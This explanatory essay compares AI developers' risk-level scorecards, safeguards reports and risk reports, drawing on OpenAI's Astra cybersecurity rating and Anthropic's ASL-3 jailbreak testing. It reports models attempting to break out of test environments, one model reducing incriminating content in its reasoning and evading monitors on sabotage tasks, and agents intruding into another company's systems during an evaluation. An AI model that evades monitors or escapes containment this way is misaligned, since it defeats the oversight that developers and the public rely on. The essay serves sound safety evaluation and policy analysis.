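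He was sorry to lose the levels anyway, because they gave outsiders a scale and a clear chart. He had used them to make his own estimates, putting GPT-4-Turbo at about 2.1 in cybersecurity and 1.5 in persuasion, where 1 is Low and 4 is Critical. OpenAI's own ratings support his view that the levels were useful. OpenAI rated o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released soon after o1, Medium for model autonomy, while o1 had been Low, so readers could see the change well before the risk reached a level that required action. With only two thresholds, both models would presumably have been rated "below High".

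The release rule also changed, though perhaps less than it seemed. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could already release a model with High capabilities if protections lowered its rating to Medium. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate protections, but the old limit applied to the rating after protections. Mowshowitz calls the new wording a large retreat from the earlier commitments but also says it is not a functional change. Both descriptions are partly right. High models could be released under either version, but the 2025 framework replaced a second rating, after protections, on the same published scale with a judgment of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

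Removing the Medium label did not make the models in that range safer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) still calls them Medium and objects that the framework encourages their deployment. OpenAI can release them much as before, but readers no longer learn how close these models are to High.

### The forms in use now

OpenAI has two sets of risk levels. Its Preparedness Framework uses High and Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties, uses Tiers 1 to 3 for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. For cyber offence and CBRN, the definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. Tier 1 covers everything below Tier 2, a range OpenAI used to divide into Low and Medium. In cybersecurity, Tier 1 ranges from help no better than public resources to material technical assistance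 with active attacks.

The loss-of-control tiers are harder to apply because each combines several abilities. A Tier 2 model has about the impact of an expert human on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI does not specify which tier applies to a model that has an expert's impact but can't evade the monitors. It describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

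Google DeepMind compares its models with critical capability levels, each describing an ability that could create severe risk without further mitigation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four domains, which are CBRN, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and describes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The company also uses an alert threshold, defined as the point at which a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. OpenAI's indicative thresholds show that a model may already have crossed a capability threshold, so an alert at Google DeepMind can come earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

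On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework to add tracked capability levels in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels start a proportionate process of assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but not yet critical. OpenAI had removed its lower levels, Low and Medium, a year earlier, but unlike Google DeepMind's new levels, they had mostly not triggered any work.

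Anthropic's Risk Reports use ordinary words, such as "very low" and "low", for the risk that remains after protections.

| Form | Levels | What the level describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High, Critical | Capability |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers 1 to 3 | Capability |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Alert threshold, tracked level, critical level | Capability, or how soon a model may reach it |
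| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Words such as "very low" and "low" | Risk after protections |

Some of these levels measure a model's capability and others measure the risk it poses, so they can't be put in one ranking, and "High" from one company doesn't contradict "low" from another. A model can have High capability in biology and still pose a low risk if its protections are good and few people are trying to misuse it.

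Verbal levels can cover threats that no test measures well, but their terms have no agreed definitions. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Fable 5 by changing "low" to "very low". Without a number or a definition for either term, a reader can't tell whether the correction halved the stated risk or cut it a hundredfold. The edit still mattered, because the same one-word difference marked a real change of judgment when Anthropic later raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

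When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used "low" in another sense, to describe the level of misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment. That describes how the model behaved in tests. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on what the model can do, where people use it and who is watching. An author who has to use such words should at least state what quantity each one describes and, if possible, give a rough range of probabilities.

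### Reached, not reached, cannot rule out

In practice, developers give one of three verdicts on whether a model has reached a threshold. "Has reached" means the evidence shows that the model has the ability. "Has not reached" means the evidence shows that the model lacks it, usually because a well-elicited model failed at something the dangerous task requires. "Cannot rule out" means the evidence shows neither.

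A developer may reach the third verdict, that it cannot rule out a capability, because the model did alarmingly well or because the tests were too easy, too few or too rushed. Better tests are likely to help only in the second case, so the developer should explain in the capability report which reason led to the verdict.

A single test often supports only one of the firm verdicts. OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. If creating a biological weapon requires troubleshooting, for example, a model that can't troubleshoot is not much of a threat, but one that can may still lack the other abilities needed. A set of tests like this can produce "has not reached" or "cannot rule out", but never "has reached".

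The developer also needs a rule for uncertain cases. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they were. Such a precautionary rating is a decision about protections, not a finding that the model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy then grouped protections into numbered levels. ASL-3 included classifiers to block help with biological weapons and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons.

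Anthropic compared Opus 4 with its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had judged to be far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 clearly did better on some of the proxy tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. These results undermined the argument that had cleared the earlier model, though they did not show that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice. Claude Sonnet 4, launched alongside Opus 4, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

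After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also decided to have protections ready for its next top model before they were needed, and it expected to learn from running them. The Opus 4 decision was therefore partly practice, which makes it weaker evidence of alarm about the model than it may first appear. Anthropic was still evaluating whether the ordinary protections would have been enough and left open a return to ASL-2. It did firmly determine that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4.

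The precautionary rating let Anthropic launch without first settling a difficult scientific question. As with Astra's biology rating, the rating added little burden because the protections already existed. If a company lacks adequate protections for a capability it can't rule out, a precautionary rating means delaying the model, and the company will be under much more pressure to find that the model is still some way from the threshold.

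### How Astra became Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI changed its verdict on Astra within 25 days. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days), from minor to severe, across many well-defended critical systems with no human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

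On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out, based on preliminary test results and some expert assessments. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

On 1 September, OpenAI stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was not enough to establish this, because Astra might have remembered some of the flaws. OpenAI's replacement test used 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far less output. During the test, it also found two zero-days, which it could not have remembered from public reports, and used them in an attack.

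The expert-led tests came closest to the definition. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a web file, the attack escaped the sandbox (the barrier meant to contain malicious code) and ran commands on the computer. Astra also linked several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

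This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and much better evidence than a high benchmark score, but it doesn't match the definition word for word. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, and the definition requires "many" critical systems. The announcement also did not explain how much the experts steered the model, although the definition excludes human intervention. It is reasonable to infer that the model could attack many systems, since browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, and a model that can break them can probably break weaker targets. A full capability report should present this as an inference.

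The result also depended on an earlier change in wording. In 2023, the first condition for Critical covered zero-days "across all software projects". The 2025 version replaced this with "many hardened real-world critical systems". The difference is large for Astra, although Mowshowitz judged that the revision left the cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged. Nothing OpenAI described on 1 September comes close to showing that the model can break all software. Under the old wording, OpenAI would have had to rely on the second condition, make a precautionary rating or leave the model at High.

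### What a single level hides

Models at the same risk level can differ greatly in ability. GPT-4o and o1 were both rated Low in cybersecurity. In hacking competitions, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school problems, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones, while o1 solved 46%, 13% and 13%. The tests were not identical, and o1 had twelve attempts at each problem where GPT-4o had ten, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

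The definition of a risk level can also leave out a serious danger just below it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level in cybersecurity depends on "automating" attacks, and that models could massively boost human hackers before they automate anything. A company that tested only for automation might miss that boost.

A risk level also doesn't show how confident the assessors are. OpenAI rated o1 Low in model autonomy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had examined an earlier version of the model and found that it performed about as well as people with two hours per task. But METR estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model had used its tools incorrectly, and it did not regard the result as a good upper limit on the model's abilities. OpenAI may still have been right to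 choose Low, but someone who read only the scorecard would have thought the rating was much more secure than it was.

The choice of categories can matter more than the ratings. GPT-4o was rated Medium overall only because of persuasion, and would have been Low without that category. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its framework's criteria for severe harm and needed solutions across society. One of those criteria is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz objects that a sufficiently persuasive model could make its harm hard to reverse, because the people it had persuaded would not want to reverse it.

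The subject has since returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations and interference in elections. The framework doesn't define tiers for it yet, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may handle this risk better than testing before release. OpenAI therefore treats manipulation as one of its main risks in this framework but not in its Preparedness Framework. The two frameworks also define severe harm very differently. The governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. Yet the top levels for cybersecurity and biology are nearly the same in both. A developer that started from the lower figures might well have set some of those thresholds lower.

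### Whether to use a scorecard

Scorecards are quick to read, which matters when a committee has to consider several models before a launch date. OpenAI said in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that structured scorecards helped it decide which protections to work on first. Scorecards also let readers compare successive models, as long as the definitions stay the same.

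The best argument for them is that they can tie a decision to a result before anyone knows the result. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2023 version, praised the idea of making safety measures and deployment depend on risk assessments "in a prespecified way". OpenAI printed its two launch rules under the ratings for o3-mini, so anyone could check that the ratings permitted the model's release. Nobody can check a launch decision this way when it rests on a long argument that ends in "the risks are acceptable".

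But a clear trigger also puts pressure on whoever sets the level. If raising it one step means months of delay, people will look hard for reasons not to, and a one-word verdict can hide a doubtful judgment. The 2023 scorecard still required judgment, because the committee had to decide whether three comparisons out of twelve were enough for a Medium and whether o1's protections should count.

A scorecard works best as an index to the longer report. Each row needs the level, the type of verdict, the main evidence against that verdict, the assessors' confidence and the version of the definition they used. For Astra on 7 August, the cybersecurity row could have read: "At least High; Critical not ruled out; preliminary tests, some possibly in the training data; low confidence; April 2025 definition." The committee could have read that in seconds and seen what to test next.

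## Writing the safeguards report

A model rated High or Critical needs protections, and staff have to show in the safeguards report that those protections are good enough.

OpenAI's safeguards report has four parts: the ways harm could occur and the protections against each, evidence that the protections work, the residual risk, and the known limits. Staff first identify the ways harm could occur. For each one, they choose protections, a way to measure how well those protections work, and an "efficacy threshold", the result that counts as good enough.

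Suppose the harm is that a novice gets help with a known biological weapon through an ordinary chat account. The protection could be a filter that blocks such help, and staff could measure how long skilled testers need to get past it. If the efficacy threshold is 40 hours and the testers need 50, the filter passes. The residual risk comes from people who will spend more than 50 hours, and from any access to the model that the filter doesn't cover. The limits of the test would include how many testers took part and whether they were as skilled as a real attacker.

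OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because staff can reuse those from earlier launches. This saves work, but evidence that a safeguard was sufficient for an earlier model may not apply to a new one. A filter that misses one dangerous request in a hundred is a bigger problem when the model gives better answers.

OpenAI used to test safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that safeguards mostly work against someone who simply asks. A determined person will look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help it should refuse.

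### The two routes to harm

OpenAI distinguishes harm by malicious users of a model from harm by a misaligned model acting on its own. A model rated High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. One rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, since it might be able to break the systems meant to contain it.

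Staff can make three kinds of claim about malicious users and five about a misaligned model.

| Route | Claim | What staff have to show | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Robustness | Users can't get the dangerous help out of the model | Red-teamers' success for a given effort; results of public bounties |
| Malicious user | Usage monitoring | Monitors catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale | Detection rates; time taken to act on alerts and to fix a known jailbreak |
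| Malicious user | Trust-based access | The people with access won't use it for severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with a watch for abuse |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Misaligned model | Value alignment | The model avoids harm in new situations, even without instructions | Red-teaming; the record of earlier deployments |
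| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions that rule the harm out | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| Misaligned model | System oversight | People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | How often monitors catch a deliberately hostile agent |
| Misaligned model | System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need | Tests of the barriers around it |

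These claims suit different harms. Monitoring works best when an attack takes weeks or needs many accounts, because staff have time to notice, but it does little against a person who needs only one answer. A claim that the model lacks autonomous capability is a finding from the capability report, so it does not carry over to a more capable model.

OpenAI's framework lets staff address each plausible path to harm with "one or more" of these claims. If a report relies on just one and that claim is false, it has no other argument that the risk is controlled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also questions some of the suggested evidence. OpenAI lists the number of jailbreaks seen in past deployments as evidence of robustness, but a low number is little evidence that the new model would withstand a skilled, persistent team. The number is useful only where society can tolerate misuse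 by a few teams. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence of value alignment, because a model that takes harmful actions very rarely may take none during testing.

### Anthropic's argument of May 2025

The fullest public example is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the first of its kind. Anthropic published it in redacted form when it activated the Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The company now makes the case for its safeguards in its Risk Reports, but the 2025 document is still worth studying because it presents the whole argument, from assumed attacker to verdict, in about 25 pages.

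The policy at the time required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's abilities with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help people obtain and use such weapons, and put significant obstacles in the way. It counted only harm beyond what an attacker could have done with tools available in 2023. It rejected two stricter readings (that it must guard against every path, however unlikely, or that the safeguards must never fail) because it judged both to be out of proportion to their benefits.

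This reading was convenient for Anthropic, which both interpreted the standard and had to meet it. But Anthropic stated the alternatives openly. When it made the commitment, almost anyone could find a jailbreak that worked on nearly every question, and Anthropic understood the standard mainly as a promise to end that.

The assumed attacker has a basic scientific or technical background but no expertise. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop of outside experts, and concluded that such a person would need weeks or months of help and have to ask dozens of questions. The protections therefore mainly have to stop what Anthropic calls a highly effective universal jailbreak, one that works across the whole subject and still gives detailed, correct answers.

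Anthropic admitted that someone might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out alone, but it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. Mowshowitz objects to the similar emphasis on sustained help in the August 2026 Risk Report, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps and a single exchange could be enough. This is the most serious objection to the argument, since nearly all its later steps assume that the attacker needs to come back.

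Anthropic used several layers of protection. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate AI models called classifiers read requests and answers as they came and blocked dangerous ones. Slower, more powerful classifiers checked conversations afterwards. Customers whose legitimate work needed unfiltered answers could apply for an exemption, and Anthropic vetted them by hand. To find and fix failures, Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $26,000 to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak, had outside firms watch forums and black markets, and made a plan for rapid repairs.

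### How Anthropic tested the protections

The main human test was a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50. Anthropic graded their answers as they went along, an advantage real attackers wouldn't have. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. The later successes show that whether testers find one depends on who they are and how long they look.

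Anthropic also compared the answers people extracted with those of a model without safeguards, by counting the important details in each. It described the unguarded model's scores as "consistently much higher". That was true of seven questions, but on the eighth the extracted answers scored 4.8 and the unguarded model's answers scored 4.4. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Anthropic counted only extracted answers that reached the pass mark, which raised their average, while people stopped improving an answer once it passed, which lowered it.

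The bigger problem was that people had attacked an older system. The filters Anthropic planned to deploy were smaller, and it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they could have been weaker. It therefore ran automated tests on the new ones:

| Test of the new filters | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 attempts, made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
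| Attacks from an earlier bounty programme (the older system blocked 93.1%) | 98.3% |
| Material from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| VCT, a public set of virology questions | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |

The low figures at the bottom are less worrying than they look because Anthropic did not want the filters to block everything in the two public sets, which leave out the most dangerous questions. The 99.7% is limited evidence because the 10,000 attempts came from only 25 questions and used methods that Anthropic already knew. The bounty result is the most useful because it compares the old and new systems on the same attacks. The share that got through fell from 6.9% with the old system to 1.7% with the new one.

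A small trial tested whether a jailbreak helps a novice. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had the protected model and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two, which had similar results, although the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems.

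This is good evidence that the model lost much of its ability when jailbroken. But with only eight people per group, a modest benefit from the jailbreak could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic warned against assuming that the result holds for other jailbreaks.

Anthropic also measured how well it could repair the filters. It trained them on variations of attacks from the first half of its red-teaming records and then tried attacks from the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. On one set of advanced biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected attackers to find some methods that quick retraining couldn't stop, and it allowed weeks or months to deal with those.

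### From the tests to the verdict

Anthropic's reasoning can be written as six steps:

1. A novice needs help over weeks or months to make and use such a weapon.
2. The easiest way to get that help would be a publicly known jailbreak that works well on almost every question.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and the ones found so far appear to make the answers worse.
4. If one becomes public, Anthropic will probably notice and fix it quickly.
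5. The other ways of getting that help are unlikely to succeed.
6. The likeliest paths to harm therefore have significant obstacles, which is how Anthropic interpreted the standard.

Anthropic estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is an unusually frank statement of residual risk, but an attacker with a two-month project might still have six to twelve days of access, enough time to ask dozens of questions. The protection is strong only if the attacker needs advice repeatedly, as problems come up during the work. Anthropic gave reasons for the estimate but no calculation. The number can be checked against experience, though, and Anthropic said it would consider burdensome fixes if jailbreaks were available much more often.

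An attacker could also find or buy a private jailbreak, abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights, use a copy someone else had stolen, or disguise the purpose of the questions. Anthropic judged each of these unlikely, mostly by reasoning rather than testing. It did not estimate their combined risk, which would be larger than the risk from any one of them.

Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining the company's biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests, and checking that it still generally caught harmful ones. The block rates from May 2025 can't be assumed to hold for the new filter. Mowshowitz noticed in the August 2026 Risk Report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A developer that relied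 only on its own testers and a bounty would have overestimated its protections.

### The evidence for Astra

OpenAI had to cover both routes to harm for Astra because the model was rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September 2026 described layers much like Anthropic's: the model is trained to refuse, classifiers block misuse, and OpenAI later detects abuse and acts against the abusers. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

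The main figure for misuse came from OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked.

To assess the risk from a misaligned model, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into another company's systems. Each model got extremely hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests without the usual cyber safeguards, so they measured the model's own behaviour. In another test, Astra had an opportunity to get around an automatic reviewer's rejection of an action but never tried.

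OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch two days later, added a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and the monitors can stop an agent automatically.

The same overview reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's production monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. If the monitors in the simulation did too, some of the fall in flags may have come from misbehaviour being harder to detect rather than less common. The test based on the Hugging Face incident avoids much of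 this problem because it counted attempts to break in. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the weakness, which belongs under known limits in any safeguards report for Astra.

### What a refusal rate shows

Astra's 91.5% refusal rate means that it failed to refuse 8.5% of the test requests, compared with 41% for Sol. This nearly fivefold reduction is good evidence that the newer model resists known attacks better, but it doesn't measure how much risk remains.

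One reason is that the average doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the attacker would need about 235 attempts, and the monitors would have many chances to notice. But if 8.5% of the attack methods work every time, anyone who learns one of them gets all 20 answers in 20 attempts. OpenAI could report 91.5% in either case. This is why Anthropic looked for universal jailbreaks and recorded the hours each one took. A committee can learn more about an attacker's prospects from those figures than from an average.

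The figure also describes only part of the system. Classifiers may block some requests that the model accepts, and an answer that gets through may be wrong or useless, so the real risk could be lower than 8.5% suggests. It could be higher if attackers find methods that the test doesn't include. The risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

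A model could refuse 100% of harmful requests by refusing everything, so a committee should see that refusal rate alongside the rate at which the safeguards interrupt legitimate work. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a higher refusal rate means a better safeguard or just a stricter one. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems, but gave no rate in the announcement.

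### The dispute over "sufficiently minimize"

On 1 September, OpenAI announced its conclusion that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, although a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. When it launched Astra on 3 September, it reported that it had completed new rounds of red-teaming.

To "sufficiently" minimize a risk is to make it small enough, but the framework doesn't say how small that is. One way to test such a standard is to ask what result would have failed it. OpenAI gave Astra's score without an efficacy threshold, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether Astra would have been ready at 85% or at 75%.

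*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this criticism in 2025. The framework specifies no level of assurance, so the commentary argues that it isn't much of a commitment. The phrase could apply to any dangerous capability, however severe, so it doesn't explain what a High model requires. The commentary also called for OpenAI to name the attackers its security should withstand and those it isn't expected to.

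The usual reply is that a fixed number would be falsely precise. Anthropic gave this reason for setting no numerical target in its 2025 report. It pointed out that no empirical evidence yet shows that AI can help individuals build and use these weapons, so there are no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk. A company that promised to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000 could not show that it had done so.

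This reply is convincing about the probability of a catastrophe, but not about the things developers already measure, such as how many hours a skilled tester needs, how long a repair takes and how often a working jailbreak is public. Anthropic put a number on the last of these. OpenAI's framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so its staff should already have numbers they could print next to the results. The critics' request for a level of assurance doesn't require a probability either. A statement such as "a team of three experts with two months should fail" would give the committee something to test. The developer would still have to judge whether this is enough, but readers could see where it had made that judgment.

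### Filters that were switched off

Anthropic's 2025 argument was mostly about whether attackers could get through its filters. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that some of its platforms had been running without those filters.

These were its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge the answers to help with training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters against biological misuse did not run on any of the platforms' traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the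 less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

The cause was a single setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also stopped flagged conversations from being recorded or sent for review. The layers of protection were supposed to back each other up, but this one mistake removed both the filter and the records that would have shown it was missing. The bounty and the black-market monitoring didn't help because both are meant to find jailbreaks, and these contractors didn't need one to avoid the filters.

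After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

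The review is reassuring, with two reservations. Anthropic itself says an attacker could probably have got in through the red-teaming role, yet staff read only about 8% of the 378 flagged transcripts from that work. Anthropic was also reassured that most conversations were short, but that matters only if an attacker needs long ones, and Mowshowitz disputes that assumption.

The Next Web also describes a separate failure involving the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed without biological filters for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not take model weights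 or reach customer data.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filter gap was still open. It had not considered that risk could arise on the feedback platforms. In August it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic had foreseen this kind of failure in its May 2025 report. It promised to keep an inventory of where its models were deployed and to test whether the protections worked consistently across products. It wrote that a period with the filters down would be worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, but expected such periods to be rare. It planned to give unfiltered access only to customers it had vetted itself. Anthropic had estimated that public jailbreaks would be available on one day in five to ten, but the filters were missing for 50,000 people on every day of those eleven months.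 The report's conclusion would be wrong for these users even if all its test results were correct.

A developer can test a safeguard well and still be mistaken about where it is switched on. In a comparable case, OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which implies that they weren't protecting the evaluation where it began. Mowshowitz suspects that anyone who claims to have beaten Anthropic's filters may well have reached the model by a route that doesn't have them.

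A safeguards report can guard against this by listing every way that people and programs reach the model, including contractor platforms, internal tools, test environments and partners' systems. Each entry should state who has access, which protections are meant to be on, and when somebody last confirmed that they were by sending a harmless test request that the filter must block. A count of blocked requests for each platform would also help, because millions of conversations without a single block would be suspicious. Anthropic wrote that finding this gap made it think similar gaps were more likely. That admission belongs in the section on known limits, along with the names of any platforms that nobody has checked.

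## Arguing the overall level of risk

A reader can't work out how much risk a company is creating from its capability and safeguards reports alone, even if both are accurate. The reports lack some facts about the world, such as how many people want to build a weapon and how much sensitive work the company has handed to its models. They may also leave out older models and models that only staff use.

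In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic analysed biological and chemical weapons risk from two models: Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model under the stronger ASL-3 protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, its most capable model still under the lighter ASL-2 protections. Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4.6 but might have added more risk because it had fewer protections.

The gap is wider for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. A capability report covers whether a model could sabotage its developer's work, but the risk also depends on whether the model would try, how many chances it gets and whether anyone would notice. Since 2025, Anthropic has been trying to write a third kind of document that combines these factors.

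### Five documents in ten months

Anthropic started with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions by itself that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's policy at the time promised that once a model crossed a threshold that none had yet reached, the company would write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had identified the risks from misaligned models and reduced them to acceptable levels. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the pilot a risk report instead of a safety case because it described the risk they found without claiming that this risk met a level set in advance.

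Anthropic (2025) found a very low but "not completely negligible" risk, and two groups of reviewers accepted that rating while doubting some of the evidence. The report drew mostly on evidence from before 20 August, ten weeks before publication. The work still had practical results, including changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from 10 February 2026, reached nearly the same rating through four claims. The first was that models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. The others were that tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6, that the model could not have hidden them from those tests, and that it was too poor at secret reasoning and long plans to do much harm under monitoring. The first claim relied heavily on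 the model's similarity to Opus 4.5, which many people had used without anyone seeing warning signs. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score its training environments from 0 to 100 for how much they encouraged models to seek power. None scored above 18, apart from a few where the grading failed.

The first Risk Report followed two weeks later. It covered the company's activities as a whole and added three threats: automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

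In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rated its risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both can be true because Anthropic estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt harm and how likely an attempt was to succeed. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6 and worked more independently, so a rare bad action could do more damage. Anthropic also gave the continuity argument less weight because the jump in ability was so large. Anthropic admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that it considered tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

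The definition of the threat also changed. In February it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but in April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes", and the second Risk Report, in August, still excluded them. The ratings therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and a like-for-like comparison might show a larger rise in risk than the ratings do.

### What a Risk Report must contain

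Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each Risk Report to include:

- the threats it covers and how Anthropic chose them
- evidence about the capabilities and behaviour of each model in scope
- the protections in place on the coverage date and how well they work
- the absolute risk from each threat, meaning what remains after protections, and whether a model has crossed the relevant threshold
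- an overall assessment of risk, and whether the benefits justify it
- plans for monitoring and reducing the risks
- a review of the past, including protections that changed or lapsed, decisions to use strong models internally between reports, and missed safety goals
- a marginal risk analysis, if Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and defends its decision partly by comparing itself with other developers.

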